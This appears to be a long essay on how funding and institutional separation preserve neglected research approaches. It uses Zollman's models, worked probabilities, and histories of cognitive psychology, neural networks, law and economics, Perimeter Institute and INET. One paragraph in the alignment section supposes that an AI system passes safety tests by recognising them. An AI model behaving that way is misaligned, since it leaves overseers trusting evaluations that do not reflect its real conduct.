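Zollman's medical researchers share their data. In practice people often learn only what others have concluded, which can be worse. Zollman's survey illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose the first person says "red" and you have drawn two blues and a red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so your combined draws are either balanced or favour red, and you might as well say "red" too. After a few such announcements, others learn almost nothing about a speaker's draw from hearing another "red". Everyone can settle on the wrong colour even when all the draws combined would indicate the right one.

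A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an established method succeeds half the time and a new one succeeds 60% of the time, but nobody knows this. A research group tries the new method five times and drops it if fewer than half of the trials succeed, that is, after two or fewer successes. The chance that it drops the better method is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{5}{i}\,0.6^{\,i}\,0.4^{\,5-i} \approx 0.317$$

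Now suppose there are four groups. If three copy the first group's verdict, the field loses the method 31.7% of the time. If each group runs five trials and they pool the results, dropping the method if nine or fewer of the 20 trials succeed, they lose it about 12.8% of the time. If each group runs five trials and decides alone, all four drop the method only about 1% of the time, since $0.317^4 \approx 0.01$.

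Separation can also preserve a worse method, because the groups don't know whether the new method is better and follow the same rules either way. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, there is about a 78% chance that at least one of the four separate groups will keep it. The table shows both cases, along with the average number of groups that continue with the method.

| How the groups decide | Good method lost | Groups keeping good method | Bad method survives somewhere | Groups keeping bad method |
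|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first verdict | 31.7% | 2.7 | 31.7% | 1.3 |
| Pool 20 trials | 12.8% | 3.5 | 24.5% | 1.0 |
| Decide alone | 1.0% | 2.7 | 78.3% | 1.3 |

Pooling puts the most groups on a good method and the fewest on a bad one. Separate groups make as many individual mistakes as copiers do, but they rarely all make the same mistake. That is their only advantage, shown in the first column, and it matters only if one group still using a good method is enough to keep it available to the rest. If that group cannot persuade the others to reconsider, the field has gained very little.

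The four groups could get nearly the same benefit without separation if they pooled their results and agreed not to decide until they had 100 trials. They would then lose the good method about 2% of the time and keep the bad one about 3% of the time. Separation is most useful when a field cannot commit to waiting, perhaps because careers and grants depend on quick results. Waiting requires 80 more trials, which may be easy in a computer experiment and very hard if each trial is a five-year research programme.

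The 1% figure also assumes that the groups make independent mistakes. If half the time they all reach the same verdict because they learned the same methods or used the same flawed test, the chance of losing the good method rises from 1% to about 16%, which is worse than pooling. Four financially separate institutes with similarly trained staff may therefore be much less independent than they appear.

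### How much separation, and what kind?

Complete isolation would preserve a good method in one place but prevent it from spreading. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2010) simulated an organization divided into subgroups whose members learn from one another, and varied the number of links between subgroups. A moderate number worked best, because too many links made the subgroups alike before they had explored enough, while too few kept discoveries from spreading beyond the subgroup that made them.

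Fang and colleagues modelled a single organization, so their result supports having semi-independent teams but does not show that the teams must be separate legal bodies. Legal independence matters in this model only if it makes the separation harder to undo.

Links between groups are only one way to keep several approaches alive for a time. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review article in a psychology journal, argues that many arrangements help groups solve problems in the same way, by giving them a wider range of solutions to compare before they agree on one. Transient diversity is variety that lasts long enough for a group to test the rival solutions, then gives way to agreement. Rosenstock and colleagues, who found many exceptions to the benefit of sparse networks, say that the need for transient diversity held in every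 model they discussed, though groups have to give up more to produce it in some models than in others.

Stubborn researchers are one source of diversity, because they keep testing an unpopular approach even when they can see other people's results. But they are also slow to give up on approaches that have failed. In a follow-up from 2010, Zollman found that either strong initial opinions or limited information could help a group, but having both was worse than having just one. Together they "make the diversity too stable", as quoted in the online glossary entry *transient diversity*. An institute founded by people who are already certain of the answer and rarely talk to outsiders would have both strong initial opinions and limited information.

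Mild bias can help for the same reason. Zollman's survey lists models in which groups do better because their members favour evidence for what they already believe, or because one part of a community ignores another. Zollman also warns that some of these mechanisms tend to split a community into camps that never agree. Nobody should encourage researchers to reason badly or ignore their colleagues for this benefit, especially since other ways to get it have fewer drawbacks.

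In these models, the remedy that sacrifices the least is to have some people deliberately work on approaches that look less promising and report what they find to everyone. Everyone can then use all the evidence, and most people can work on whatever currently seems best. But this kind of exploration is a public good. The explorers give up time they could have spent on something more likely to succeed, while the whole field benefits from what they learn. Left to themselves, people will probably do too little of it, so someone has to pay for it, whether a funder that deliberately spreads its grants or an institute with a mandate to explore.

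This suggests that separating decisions is more valuable than separating information. An exploratory institute can read and publish everything, provided it is free to continue when the majority stops and uses a different stopping rule. If all four groups in the example saw all 20 trials and used the same rule, they would reach the same verdict however independent they were. An institute that had promised to continue for 100 trials would keep testing after the others had reached their verdict.

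### Where alignment differs from the models

The assumption most likely to fail in alignment is that **feedback is clear**. In the models, a trial succeeds or fails, everyone can see which, and a success always means the same thing. But an alignment method might pass every test only because the AI system has learned to recognize tests, or because the problem appears only in more capable systems. Suppose a useless method passes 60% of the available tests. A single group using the rule above would keep it 68% of the time. Pooling 20 tests would raise the chance of keeping it to 87%, because more data from a misleading test makes the wrong answer look more certain.

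Separate groups might escape this problem, but only if they used different tests, so that a method had to succeed by several unrelated standards. Variety in how alignment researchers check their work may therefore matter at least as much as variety in their methods. Unclear feedback also makes it harder to end the diversity. If no result could ever persuade an institute to drop its approach, disagreement would continue, and outsiders could not tell a neglected insight from a dead end.

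Time is the other major difference. Zollman ran each simulation until the group settled, however long that took. If each round took a month, the complete network of 100 researchers would have settled in less than two years, and the ring would have taken about 165 years. These figures come from a choice between two almost identical options, so they are not a forecast for any real field. But anyone who expects AI systems far more capable than people within a few years has reason to worry about delay.

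Zollman recommends connected groups when speed matters and isolated ones when accuracy matters most. Alignment may need both speed and accuracy. If a serious mistake with a very capable system would be irreversible, accuracy matters a great deal, but there may be little time to achieve it. Short timelines also make it harder to recover from a wrong turn, since a field that has abandoned an approach may need years to train people in it again. The models suggest a compromise in which researchers share evidence quickly while a small number of people keep exploring, but they don't establish how small that number should be.

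The harm from keeping a bad method also depends on who keeps it. A research institute that persists with a failed idea wastes salaries and computing time, but a frontier lab that relies on it to control a powerful system could put many other people at risk. In the four-group example, a 78% chance that someone keeps the bad method is tolerable if the groups only publish papers, but alarming if any of them can deploy it. This favours separation among researchers much more than among developers.

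Some participants may also benefit from a particular answer. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some agents promote a fixed view whatever the evidence, and connected communities did better than sparsely connected ones. Companies have commercial reasons to prefer methods that also improve their products, so an isolated institute that got most of its information from one company could be easier to mislead than one with many contacts.

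The models of Kitcher and Zollman start with a fixed list of options. Their researchers can neglect an option or return to it, but they cannot invent one. Landscape models, such as the simulation of AI advice by Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, come closer to invention because their teams can reach strategies that nobody held at the start. Teams may have to try worse strategies before they reach the best one, so it can make sense to continue with an inferior approach. That strengthens the case for exploration but also makes exploration harder to judge, since poor results no longer show that an institute should stop.

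## Did separate money and a separate home bring dismissed approaches back?

Models can show how a field might lose a good approach, but history is better evidence of whether a new institution has ever saved one. Cognitive psychology, neural networks, and the economic analysis of law were each outside the mainstream when they got money of their own, and each later spread. The money probably helped all three, but each had begun before it arrived, and most of the people it supported already worked at universities.

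### Cognitive psychology at Harvard

Behaviourists held that psychology should study only behaviour, because nobody can observe another person's mental events. By the early 1940s they had remade experimental psychology in the United States, as George Miller recalls in *The cognitive revolution* (2003). He was then a graduate student at Harvard with an interest in speech, and had to learn to describe ideas about the mind in behaviourist terms, such as "discrimination" for perception and "learning" for memory. Scientists' reputations could depend on how well they translated such ideas.

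But behaviourism never dominated all of psychology. Miller points out that social and clinical psychologists had kept talking about the mind, as had researchers abroad such as Frederic Bartlett in Cambridge and Jean Piaget in Geneva. Braat, Engelen and colleagues argue in *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism* that historians have probably overestimated the influence of famous schools such as behaviourism. If so, its opponents had less to overturn than is usually thought.

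In 1960 Miller and Jerome Bruner, a Harvard social psychologist, founded the Center for Cognitive Studies at the university. By October the Center had $270,000 in grants, including $125,000 from the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, and $20,000 from the Ford Foundation, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Psychological Center Seeks Financial Aid* (1960). The directors were negotiating with two federal agencies for more. But the main support was to come from Harvard, which promised professors' salaries, a substantial grant and a building. The Center started with eight faculty members and no permanent home.

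The Center had outside money, but it belonged to a university that also employed B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist. Carnegie also gave Harvard $300,000 over three years, mainly for Skinner's work on teaching machines, according to The Harvard Crimson's *University Receives Carnegie Grant To Study Use of Teaching Machines*. Carnegie Corporation's *Annual Report for 1962* (1962) lists payments to Harvard that year of $100,000 for programmed instruction, the kind of teaching the machines delivered, and $50,000 for "research on thought processes", which was probably the Center's grant. Four other universities received a total of $126,400 for work on thought processes. Carnegie was thus funding two rival schools at the same university, and several groups within one of those schools. This resembles the deliberate spreading of grants that the models support, and it did not require a new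 institute.

The Center did bring together people whom a department would have struggled to hire. *Instituting the science of mind* (Cohen-Cole, 2007) reports that two Harvard sociologists blocked Bruner's appointment to their department in 1945 because they thought his interests lay too far outside their field. The Center brought in linguists such as Noam Chomsky and Roman Jakobson, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, and Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions. They worked alongside psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Ulric Neisser. Miller and Chomsky wrote together on the formal analysis of language, while others studied perception, memory and how children think.

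At first, the members shared ideas and invented research methods together. Cohen-Cole found that several years later they were mostly working in parallel. The Center closed in 1972.

By then the Center had trained many young researchers, which was probably its main influence on the rest of psychology. Harvard University's exhibition announcement, *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (2007), credits the Center's alumni with founding cognitive science programmes all over the world. Dan Slobin, one of Bruner's students, recalls in a tribute on the Association for Psychological Science website that Bruner involved him in the Center from the start and later helped him get a job at Berkeley. *An empirical analysis of trends in psychology* (Robins, Gosling and Craik, 1999) used three measures of prominence and found that cognitive psychology overtook behavioural psychology during the 1970s.

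More money followed once the approach had become respectable. In the late 1970s, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation was considering a large investment in artificial intelligence. Miller persuaded its staff to support a broader field that also included psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. Sloan then gave grants to several universities on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. One of the smaller grants helped Michael Gazzaniga start what became cognitive neuroscience.

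Computers and linguistics explain at least as much of this history as the Center does. In the early 1950s Miller tried to apply Claude Shannon's theory of information to psychology. Shannon had modelled language as a Markov process, in which each item depends only on a limited number of items before it. That suited behaviourists, who thought in terms of stimuli and responses. Chomsky's work convinced Miller that no Markov process could account for natural language, and that a better theory needed rules of grammar. Those rules are hypotheses about what happens in a speaker's mind, not behaviour. Meanwhile, Simon and Allen Newell were using computers to simulate thinking, which gave psychologists a precise way to describe a mental process.

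Miller dates the conception of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, when Newell, Simon and Chomsky all presented work at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two years later, according to the US Social Science Research Council's *Simulating Cognition*, Miller helped Simon and Newell run a three-week training institute on simulating thought. The Center's founders had therefore changed their minds before it existed.

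The closest comparison is Newell and Simon's group at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. By 1960 it had developed its own version of the approach without the Center, although it too soon received Carnegie money. The Center may have spread cognitive psychology faster by training people and finding them jobs, but the approach would probably have grown without it.

### Neural networks in Canada

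A neural network learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. In the early 2000s most AI researchers preferred other methods, but in 2004 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to start the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme. CIFAR (2024) gives this account in an article celebrating Hinton's Nobel Prize in physics, and presents the programme as the start of a thaw after an "AI winter".

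CIFAR had supported Hinton long before the programme began. He had belonged to CIFAR's first programme, on AI, robotics and society, according to its *Our Story*. In another CIFAR article, Hinton recalls moving to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship that let him do research while teaching at the University of Toronto.

The 2004 programme worked in a similar way. CIFAR is a separate organisation, but the researchers stayed at their universities, with Bengio in Montreal and another longtime member, Yann LeCun, in New York. Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* describes CIFAR's programmes as a way to connect researchers across borders and disciplines. CIFAR gave a scattered minority money and a reason to meet, while the universities provided most of the other things they needed, including students.

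The members kept publishing papers while neural networks were unpopular, then won over the field by outperforming other methods on its standard tests. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a contest to identify the contents of photographs. Entrants could make five guesses for each picture, and all five of the network's guesses were wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Other researchers could understand that result without sharing Hinton's view of the brain. In 2018 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize.

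But the winning network also depended on data and hardware that CIFAR did not provide. Krizhevsky trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had built in the United States, using two graphics chips that Nvidia had designed for video games. The data and chips explain the timing better than CIFAR's support does. CIFAR had supported Hinton for 25 years by then, but neural networks took over only when there was enough data and computing power to show what they could do.

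Chips and data cannot be the whole explanation, because they were available to everyone, including researchers who preferred other methods. The people who made the most of them already knew how to train neural networks, and CIFAR's money had helped keep some of those people in touch with each other. The hardware would have been less useful if nobody had kept working on neural networks, though those who did might have achieved little without it.

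Neural network researchers would probably have persisted without CIFAR's programme. Hinton had a secure university post, and a Swiss group outside the programme had also trained neural networks on graphics chips and won image-recognition contests in 2011. Losing the programme might have delayed the approach's success by some years, but someone else would probably have noticed its potential. Much of the evidence that CIFAR played a larger role comes from CIFAR itself, which has an interest in emphasizing it.

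Neural networks are still the best of the three examples of a field nearly giving up on an approach too early. But they later crowded out rival methods, and the decline Koch and Peterson describe came only about ten years after CIFAR started its programme. Supporting a neglected approach can make a field more diverse for a while, then less diverse if the approach wins.

### Law and economics

Scholars of law and economics judge legal rules largely by their costs and benefits. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, give the example of negligence. On the economic view, a person has a duty to take a precaution only if it costs no more than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. A $1,000 fence is worth building to prevent a 2% chance of a $100,000 loss, because the expected loss is $2,000. Economists applied similar reasoning to broken contracts, monopolies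 and punishment.

The law and economics school started at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s, according to Fortune's *Law and economics 2.0* (2008), but for decades it stayed on the fringe of legal thought. Two conservative foundations then paid to spread it, first the Liberty Fund and later the John M. Olin Foundation. Olin spent more than $68 million on it between 1977 and 2002, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*. The Roundtable, an association of donors, presents this as a model of effective giving.

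Olin spent about $50 million on scholarship within law schools, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus*. The foundation paid for professors, students, conferences and research centres at universities including Chicago, Harvard, Yale and Stanford. Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift* reports that Stanford's programme, which received $8.2 million from Olin in total, had hosted talks by 135 scholars, produced 296 working papers and awarded 369 research grants to faculty and students. Olin also kept its commitments for a long time, and its $10 million gift to Harvard Law School was the last of an 18-year relationship (Harvard Law School, 2003).

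The Law and Economics Center, which the law professor Henry Manne set up, was closer to a separate institute. It opened in 1974 at the University of Miami, moved to Emory University in 1980, and eventually settled at George Mason University. It paid for people with graduate degrees in economics to train as lawyers, and taught economics to judges.

Politics, rather than the money, could explain why law and economics gained ground. American politics was moving to the right at the time, and the field's early scholars criticized many of the regulations that conservatives wanted to remove. Law schools might have hired more of these scholars, and presidents might have appointed more sympathetic judges, without help from Olin or Manne. Outputs such as Stanford's 296 papers don't rule this out, since they don't show what the same professors would have written without the money.

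### A test on judges

Manne's courses allow a better test. The two-week courses ran from 1976 to 1998, usually at a beachside hotel, with all expenses paid and families welcome. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, who favoured free markets, and Paul Samuelson, who was more liberal. George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that Manne gave the liberal economists safe topics such as supply and demand, so the balance was less even than it looked. Businesses had their own reasons to pay. Manne emphasised antitrust law when he asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, and all eleven agreed.

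A simple comparison of judges who attended with judges who did not would be misleading, since the two groups differed beforehand. Ash and colleagues instead compared judges who all attended at some point but did so in different years. Their basic equation is

$$Y_{ijct} = \alpha_j + \alpha_{ct} + \gamma Z_{jt} + X'_{ijct}\beta + \epsilon_{ijct}$$

$Y_{ijct}$ is the outcome of case *i* for judge *j* in court *c* and year *t*. $\alpha_j$ accounts for each judge's usual tendencies, including those associated with party, and $\alpha_{ct}$ accounts for anything that affected the whole court that year. $Z_{jt}$ is 1 in the years after the judge attended and 0 before, so $\gamma$ measures how much the judge changed after attending, relative to colleagues. $X_{ijct}$ is a set of other characteristics, and $\epsilon_{ijct}$ is what remains unexplained.

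Two features make the comparison more convincing. For years there were more applicants than places, and Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, so some had to wait for a later course. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges on the same court in the same year should have seen similar cases. The data covered about 200,000 appeal decisions and a million criminal sentences.

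| Outcome | Change after the course | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations | The effect fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | Votes may already have been shifting |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up 5–30 percentage points | The data cover only 5% of cases |
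| Chance of a prison sentence | Up about 6 percentage points | Earlier trends may have contributed |
| Length of sentences | Up about 20% | The result depends more on statistical choices |

These are large effects for a two-week course, and their pattern fits what the judges learned. Conservative votes did not clearly increase in cases unrelated to economics, where we might expect an increase if the judges had simply been moving to the right. Prison sentences became more common for most crimes, but not clearly for drug crimes, which fits with Friedman's habit of opening lectures by arguing for legalizing drugs.

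The timing is the weakest point. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, votes in regulatory cases were already changing in the three years before the course. This pattern disappeared under some reasonable adjustments, but Ash and colleagues admit that some judges may have signed up because their views were changing. The result on regulation also does not hold when courts and years with more cases are given more weight. On antitrust, the subject that attracted the corporate donors, the main sample contained only about 100 cases and the results were mixed. The abstract of an earlier working paper by Ash and colleagues reported that judges favoured laxer antitrust enforcement after the course, but the later abstract omits this.

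Ash and colleagues also estimate how much the courses contributed to the wider change in the courts. The share of appeal votes that were conservative rose by about 20 percentage points from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. If the course raised a judge's share by five points, their lowest estimate, and 40% of judges attended, it accounts for two of those 20 points (0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02), or 10% of the change. Their highest estimate, 30 points, would give 60%, but that estimate covers only the first few years after the course and comes from a small sample.

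If the lower estimate is right, politics and other causes account for most of the shift. But the calculation counts only the votes of judges who attended. Those judges also wrote 28,720 lead opinions, which later appeal decisions cited more than 300,000 times, so their influence on other judges could be considerable.

The approach was also reaching judges who had not attended. When Ash and colleagues included these judges in the comparison, the effect on economic language was no longer significant. They attribute this to the judges picking up economics from other sources, and faster. Law schools are an obvious possible source, and Olin was paying many of them to teach economics. The study cannot separate the effect of Olin's law school funding from the general change in legal opinion.

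Even with these doubts, the study is the strongest evidence from the three histories that paying to spread a minority approach can change what a profession does. But it measures whether the course persuaded judges, not whether their decisions improved. Ash and colleagues think judges found the course convincing partly because economics is a rigorous discipline and because its teachers had reputations to protect. Free holidays and new professional contacts may have helped too. A rich funder could use similar methods to promote an approach that was wrong.

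Law and economics succeeded, but it didn't remain the school its early supporters knew. One observer told Fortune that it had become "incredibly mathematical, very niche". The Olin Foundation closed in 2005 because its founder had wanted the money spent within a generation, and the movement lost a major source of support.

### Money without a separate home

CIFAR and Olin worked largely through people who kept their university posts. Even the Harvard Center, which was expected to get its own building, relied on professors whose salaries Harvard paid. A separate building, or even a separate employer, may therefore not be what brought dismissed approaches back.

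The money may have mattered more because it gave people opportunities their departments were unlikely to arrange. Bruner could work with linguists, Hinton could meet the few others who took neural networks seriously, and Manne could train economists as lawyers. Students and young researchers could join a minority without giving up hope of an ordinary career. University posts also made it easier to reach the mainstream. Slobin could move from the Center to Berkeley, and law students could learn economics from professors on their own faculty.

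This arrangement has an obvious weakness: it depends on universities being willing to employ the minority. Miller, Bruner and Hinton were already established professors when they got their money, and the Chicago school had survived for decades before it received Olin money. People with less standing might need an institute that could hire them. The three histories also leave out similar efforts that failed, so they cannot show how often this kind of support works. None of them involved opponents of a ruling school founding a separate employer to get away from it.

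## What happened when institutes were founded against a dominant school?

The Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada came closer to giving a minority its own employer. Lee Smolin, one of its first professors, publicly accused a dominant school of crowding out its rivals. The Institute for New Economic Thinking in New York and the economics programme of the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico also grew out of complaints about a dominant way of thinking.

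An institute founded against a dominant school can succeed in three ways: it can help a rival approach survive, help it grow, or change the dominant school. Each needs separate evidence, because an approach can survive for decades at one institute without any other institution hiring people to work on it, and a dominant school can change for reasons unrelated to its critics.

### The dispute over string theory

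Physicists have two successful theories that do not fit together. General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, while quantum theory explains particles and the other forces. String theory tries to unite them by treating particles as tiny vibrating strings. Loop quantum gravity, which Smolin co-founded, applies quantum theory to space and time themselves, without trying to explain the other forces.

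String theory was well ahead of other approaches to quantum gravity before Perimeter existed. In *Strings, loops and others* (1997), Carlo Rovelli, another founder of loop quantum gravity, counted about 123 papers on quantum gravity in an average month, 69 of them on string theory and 25 on loop quantum gravity. He called the count "amateurish". By the formula used earlier for alignment, the effective number of approaches was 2.7.

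Smolin (2005) argued in *Why No ‘New Einstein’?* that such a lead could sustain itself because physicists who join a large research programme have powerful senior colleagues to promote them and familiar techniques that produce papers quickly. Those who start their own programmes must develop the ideas and the techniques together, so they publish less and are cited less. Smolin complained that young theorists who pursued alternatives to string theory struggled greatly to find any academic post in the United States. According to his count, quoted in First Things' *String orthodoxy*, American research universities had appointed three assistant professors in fifteen years to work on other approaches to quantum gravity, all in one research group.

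In *Guest Blogger*, the string theorist Joseph Polchinski attributed what Smolin blamed on sociology mostly to "a difference of scientific judgment". He pointed out that string theorists could easily move to other areas of physics and would do so if those looked more promising. Instead, leading researchers from other areas were taking up ideas from string theory.

One such difference concerned background independence. In general relativity, the shape of space and time depends on what they contain, so Smolin thought a quantum theory of gravity should not assume a fixed shape. Most calculations in string theory do assume one. Polchinski replied that this assumption was a feature of the mathematical language, not the physics, and that Maldacena duality, a conjecture that fixes the shape of space only at the edges, had largely solved the problem. Smolin (2007) answered in *Lee Smolin's response*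 that nobody had proved the conjecture in its strongest form, and that even that form would provide only a weak kind of background independence.

Experiments could not settle the argument because the relevant distance is, according to Polchinski, about 10⁻³³ centimetres, which would have to be magnified a trillion trillion times to reach the size of an atom. Without a decisive test, physicists also disagreed about when to abandon string theory. *Contested Boundaries* (Ritson and Camilleri, 2015) quotes Dan Friedan, a critic of the theory, as saying that scientists have a responsibility to recognize failure. At a conference in 2003, the string theorist David Gross urged colleagues never to give up.

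Rovelli's opinion is some of the best evidence for Polchinski's side. He worked on string theory's main rival, yet wrote in 1997 that string theory was "without doubt, the leading and most promising candidate". But this doesn't fully answer Smolin, who complained that so few people could find jobs working on rival approaches. As Kitcher's model shows, a field may do better if many people work on the approach that looks worse. Polchinski accepted that it was worth asking whether young physicists got enough encouragement to think about big questions in new ways. Smolin still thought string theory was worth exploring, but wanted to end the attitude that it was the "only game in town".

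### Whom Perimeter hired

Perimeter began with a donor's interest in physics. When Mike Lazaridis, who made a fortune from the BlackBerry phone, was an engineering student, a lecturer described an experiment showing that distant particles can behave in strangely connected ways. According to Perimeter Institute's account of its founding, Lazaridis hoped that someone would reconcile relativity with quantum theory, and he initially put up more than $100 million, a third of his net worth at the time. That account contains no grievance against string theory. Smolin brought that concern, and Rovelli calls him "the ideological force" behind the institute.

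According to Perimeter Institute, its first nine researchers were three string theorists, four people who worked on other approaches to quantum gravity, and two who worked on quantum information, the study of how quantum systems store and process information. Polchinski joined the first scientific advisory committee. Over the next few years, Perimeter recruited Thomas Thiemann, who worked on quantum gravity, but also the string theorists Jaume Gomis and Freddy Cachazo. Robert Myers, one of the original string theorists, became director in 2019.

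Researchers working on rivals to string theory therefore held a much larger share of Perimeter's early positions than of those in American physics departments, but Perimeter never excluded string theorists. In *Guest Post*, Polchinski (2007) countered Smolin by citing work on Maldacena duality by Myers and another of Smolin's Perimeter colleagues.

The camps did not always understand each other, even when they worked in the same building. *Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?* (2024), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, describes a talk at Perimeter where string theorists wanted to learn from specialists in another area, but the discussion got stuck on what the speakers meant by "dimension".

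### Did string theory's rivals survive and grow?

The clearest case of survival is in a neighbouring subject, quantum foundations, which asks what quantum theory means and why it works. Robert Spekkens finished his doctorate around 2001, when few institutions were hiring young physicists to study such questions. Perimeter offered him a postdoctoral post and later a faculty job, and Spekkens says his career might have gone differently without the institute. Quantum foundations had received almost no support in the United States for decades, but it was also gaining respect because, as Smolin wrote in 2005, progress in quantum information had shown there were important results to find.

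Loop quantum gravity would probably have survived without Perimeter. Smolin said that researchers outside the United States pursued it much more vigorously than those inside. Several of Perimeter's recruits already had good positions. Thiemann came from a Max Planck Institute in Germany, and Lucien Hardy, who works on quantum foundations, had a long-term fellowship at Oxford. Moving an established researcher adds to a field only if the new post allows better work, or if someone similar takes the old one. Perimeter may have contributed more by training new researchers. It now has 70 postdoctoral researchers and 79 doctoral students, though they work across all of theoretical physics.

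Some evidence suggests that research on loop quantum gravity grew. A forum discussion, *String theory vs loop quantum gravity citation rates in 2006*, lists totals for papers that librarians at a German physics laboratory labelled by subject. Papers on loop quantum gravity and related models rose from 64 in 2000 to 100 in 2006, while string theory papers fell from 949 to 721, so string theory's lead shrank from about 15 to one to about seven to one.

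But Perimeter cannot have caused all of the rise. The librarians had labelled only 45 loop papers in 1997, and the number was already growing before Perimeter's researchers arrived. The counts also depend heavily on how a loop paper is defined. Rovelli's count for 1997 implies about 300 a year, nearly seven times the librarians' figure. And the totals don't show how many of the later papers came from Perimeter.

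String theorists still outnumber their main rivals by about ten to one, according to *Subjectifying Objectivity* (2020), a study based on 50 interviews with researchers in both camps.

Opinion is more evenly divided. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,675 people, mostly readers of a physics magazine and members of the American Physical Society, about quantum gravity. String theory got 18.9% of the votes, loop quantum gravity 12.7%, and all the non-string approaches together 23.1%. Anyone could take part online, so the results may not represent physicists in general, and one of the survey's authors works at Perimeter. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025) found a larger lead for string theory at a specialist conference in 2024, with 21% against 6% for loop quantum gravity. Loop quantum gravity may have more sympathy among physicists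 in general than among specialists, perhaps because its founders have written popular books.

### Why string theory lost its share of jobs

The dominant school lost ground in hiring. The physicist Erich Poppitz compiled first faculty appointments in theoretical particle physics in the United States and Canada from a website where people report job offers. A forum thread, *Sociology of Physics*, lists the yearly averages, which can be used to calculate shares of appointments.

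| Period | All hires per year | String theory hires per year | String theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| 2002–2004 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 2005–2007 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| 2008–2010 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| 2011–2013 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| 2014 | 9 | 1 | 11% |

String theorists' share of hires started to fall before Smolin's 2005 article, when Perimeter was still small. At first this was mainly because departments hired more people in other subjects. The number of string theorists they hired fell most sharply around 2008, two years after Smolin and the mathematician Peter Woit published books attacking string theory. Those books may have had some effect. Ritson and Camilleri quote the string theorist Michael Duff as saying that two European string theory research networks lost their funding shortly after the books appeared. The timing alone does not show that the books were responsible.

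Other causes are at least as plausible. According to 4gravitons, the peak around 1999 was a temporary fashion that followed exciting results in string theory, and later fashions often followed experiments. For example, departments hired neutrino specialists when the United States made neutrino experiments a priority. In *Latest from the Rumor Mill*, Woit (2012) blamed the shortage of jobs on the weak economy and other physicists' lack of enthusiasm for particle theory. The remaining jobs went almost entirely to people working on cosmology or on models that experiments might test. Woit had reason to welcome string theory's decline, but he thought someone with an idea outside the "narrow mainstream" still had no chance of a permanent job in the United States.

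String theory shrank, but its rivals in quantum gravity did not get the jobs. This counts against the idea that string theorists permanently controlled hiring. It also supports Smolin's broader complaint that departments prefer popular subjects, since one popular subject replaced another.

The figures may also exaggerate the decline, because Poppitz had to decide who counted as a string theorist. The blog 4gravitons once classified the talks at the field's main annual conference and found that most used nothing unique to string theory. Many physicists who built their reputations on string theory now work on related subjects, and their students still have an advantage in the job market. The blog calls this wider influence "string friendliness" and argues that it still dominates, even though most jobs no longer go to string theorists in the strict sense.

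Those changes of subject are the strongest evidence that the dominant school itself changed. 4gravitons' *Most of String Theory Is Not String Pheno* (2016) reports that the largest group of string theorists was by then studying quantum field theory, the mathematical framework behind modern particle physics. Ritson and Camilleri also noticed that many had turned from uniting the forces to problems in cosmology and quantum field theory. String theorists had their own reasons to move. Maldacena duality, which links gravity to quantum field theory, gave them new problems, and the 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating gave them something to explain. Perimeter's string theorists contributed to this work, but nothing suggests that the institute's critics of string theory caused the change.

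### New money for economics after 2008

The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) opposed the dominant school more openly from the start. In October 2009, after the financial crisis, the investor George Soros pledged $50 million to it. *Soros to invest $50m in economic think-tank* (Rappeport, 2009) quotes him as calling economics "a dogma whose time has passed". Some economists thought the profession had become too attached to free-market ideas.

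INET's *Reacting to the Crash* describes an advisory board of nearly 40 people, including six winners of the Nobel Prize in economics. The advisers included Joseph Stiglitz, a prominent critic of free-market policies, and Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. Economists of this standing could get their views heard anywhere in the field, but they had also succeeded under the system that INET wanted to change.

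INET had plenty of money. Soros's Open Society Foundations gave it $130 million over about 12 years, including a final grant of $23.5 million, according to INET's announcement. That is almost twice what the Olin Foundation spent on law and economics, though inflation accounts for part of the difference. The investor William Janeway and his wife Weslie gave $25 million in an earlier campaign, which INET hoped would make it self-sustaining. INET also funded work inside universities. In 2012, for example, it provided core funding for a new economics centre at Oxford, which had a five-year budget of more than $25 million, according to the Oxford Martin School (2012).

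INET's influence is easiest to see in teaching. Riley (2009), in *Soros launches new economic think tank*, welcomed its aim of making university courses less dependent on advanced mathematics. In 2013 INET helped start CORE, a project in which economists from several countries wrote a free introductory textbook. The book introduces inequality, environmental damage and the limits of markets much earlier than a traditional course would. University College London and many other universities adopted it. It is harder to say whether students came to think differently, because the departments that chose the book may already have wanted a different kind of course.

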